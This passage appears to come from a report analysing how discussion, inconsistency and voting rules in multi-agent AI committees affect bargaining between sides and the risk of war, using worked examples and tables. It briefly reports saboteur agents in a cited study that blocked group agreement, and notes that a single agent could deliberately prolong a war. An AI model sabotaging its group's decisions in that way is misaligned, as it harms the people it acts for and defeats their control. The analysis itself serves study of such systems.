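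Now let discussion raise the first side's minimum by s₁ and the second side's by s₂. The first side's share must then lie between

40 + s₁ and 60 − s₂

and the width of the range is

20 − s₁ − s₂

Every point by which either group becomes more demanding removes one point from the range.

| Change in the minimum | Acceptable shares for the first side | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Both fall by 8 | 32 to 68 | 36 |
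| No change | 40 to 60 | 20 |
| Only the first side's rises by 8 | 48 to 60 | 12 |
| Both rise by 8 | 48 to 52 | 4 |
| Both rise by 10 | Exactly 50 | 0 |
| Both rise by 12 | None | – |

If both minimums rise by more than 10, no division satisfies both sides, and they fight. Each ends up with 40, although an even split would have given each 50.

A settlement can fail even if some shares remain acceptable to both sides. Suppose a mediator proposes a share chosen at random between 40 and 60. Without a shift, both sides would accept any such proposal. If both minimums rise by 8, they would accept only proposals between 48 and 52, a fifth of the original range.

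A rise of 8 in the smallest share a group will accept, from 40 to 48, could have several causes. The members might convince themselves that they have a 58% chance of winning everything instead of 50%, or that the war will cost them 2 instead of 10. Or they might keep both estimates and decide that accepting less than 48 would be humiliating. All three give the same settlement range, but better information could correct only the first two.

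#### When only one side becomes more demanding

A designer might want a demanding committee if the other side does not have one. Suppose the two sides settle in the middle of the range. If only the first side's minimum rises by 12, the range becomes 52 to 60, so the first side gets 56 instead of 50 and the second gets 44. If both minimums rise by 12, they fight and get 40 each.

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each side would like to be the only one with a demanding committee, but it does better with an accommodating committee if its opponent is demanding. Two designers who test their systems only against accommodating opponents could both conclude that a demanding committee works well, then find that their systems cannot make a deal with each other.

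#### When discussion makes the sides more cautious

If discussion lowers both minimums by 8, the range widens to between 32 and 68, and a war becomes easier to avoid. But some of the new settlements are bad for one side, since a group that accepts 35 gets less than the 40 it could expect from fighting. If only the first side becomes more cautious, the middle of the range falls from 50 to 46, so it gets 4 points less from a settlement at the midpoint, even when the two sides would have settled anyway.

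Group polarization would lower the minimum a committee would accept if it already leans toward settling, and raise it if the committee leans toward fighting. The utilitarian shift would favour settlement if members cared equally about both sides, because fighting destroys 20 of the 100 points and any settlement preserves them all. If members counted only their own side's gains, they would no longer have that reason to settle for less than 40.

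#### How large a shift has to be

The experiments on discussion measure ratings, votes and actions, not minimum shares. A one-point rise on a seven-point scale could correspond to a rise of 2 or 20 in the minimum share, or to no rise at all, so we cannot tell whether the shifts in those experiments are large enough to prevent a settlement.

A settlement can survive a larger shift when fighting would cause greater losses. If each side's losses from war would be 3, the range of settlements runs from 47 to 53, and a rise of 8 on one side eliminates it. If each side's losses would be 30, the range runs from 20 to 80, and even a rise of 8 on both sides leaves a range of 28 to 72. Group shifts are therefore most likely to cause conflicts with small expected losses, such as a trade dispute or a limited cyberattack. These can still lead to conflicts with large losses if the sides misjudge how events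 will develop.

Inconsistent decisions can prevent a settlement even when the average minimums would allow one. Suppose each committee's minimum is 40 in half of its runs and 52 in the other half, independently of the other side. The average is 46, which would allow settlements from 46 to 54. But in a quarter of disputes both minimums are 52, so no settlement is possible. An even split works only when both are 40, which also happens in a quarter of disputes. A designer should therefore check both the minimum's average and how much it varies between runs.

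### Deadlock when the default is to keep fighting

A deadlock can prevent a settlement without changing what anyone would accept. Suppose two sides are at war, each has five agents, and the offer is an even split. Each agent votes to accept with 90% probability. The war ends only if both groups accept, because both sides keep fighting by default.

| How each group decides | One group accepts | Both groups accept |
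|---|---|---|
| Majority, with independent votes | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Unanimity, with independent votes | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Either rule, with identical votes | 90.0% | 81.0% |

When accepting a settlement requires unanimity and the agents vote independently, the war continues in about 65% of cases, even though all ten agents are strongly inclined to accept. With payoffs of 50 for settling and 40 for fighting, each side's expected payoff is 43.5, compared with 49.8 under majority rule. As in Kim's crisis game, the outcome depends heavily on which action requires agreement. The effect is stronger here because either group can block the settlement.

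When both sides require unanimity, any one of the ten agents could also deliberately prolong the war, much as the saboteurs in Berdoz's study kept their groups from agreeing on a number.

Voting again would help if the agents made a fresh decision each time. With a 34.9% chance of success per vote, the two sides would settle within five votes about 88% of the time. But agents that can see their earlier answers may repeat them, as GPT-4.1 tended to do in debates about blame. The same agent might then block a settlement in every vote, and losses from the war would keep rising.

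A committee that needs unanimity for any change is less likely to start a war, but it may also be unable to end one. So if a composite AI system refuses to attack in a test, that provides little evidence about whether it will stop fighting once a war has begun.

Disagreement within a group over the minimum share to accept can have the same effect as a more demanding group. Suppose the five agents on each side would accept shares of at least 36, 38, 40, 42 and 50. Under majority rule, a group accepts an offer of 40 because three of its agents do, so the settlement range runs from 40 to 60. Under unanimity, the most demanding agent sets each group's minimum at 50, so an even split is the only possible settlement.

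In this case, discussion could make a settlement easier even if it made the median agent slightly more demanding. If the agents on each side all moved to their average of 41.2, the possible settlements would range from 41.2 to 58.8 under both rules. That range is slightly narrower than before under majority rule and much wider under unanimity. But if the other four agents on each side moved up to the most demanding agent's 50, an even split would be the only possible settlement under majority rule, as it already is under unanimity.
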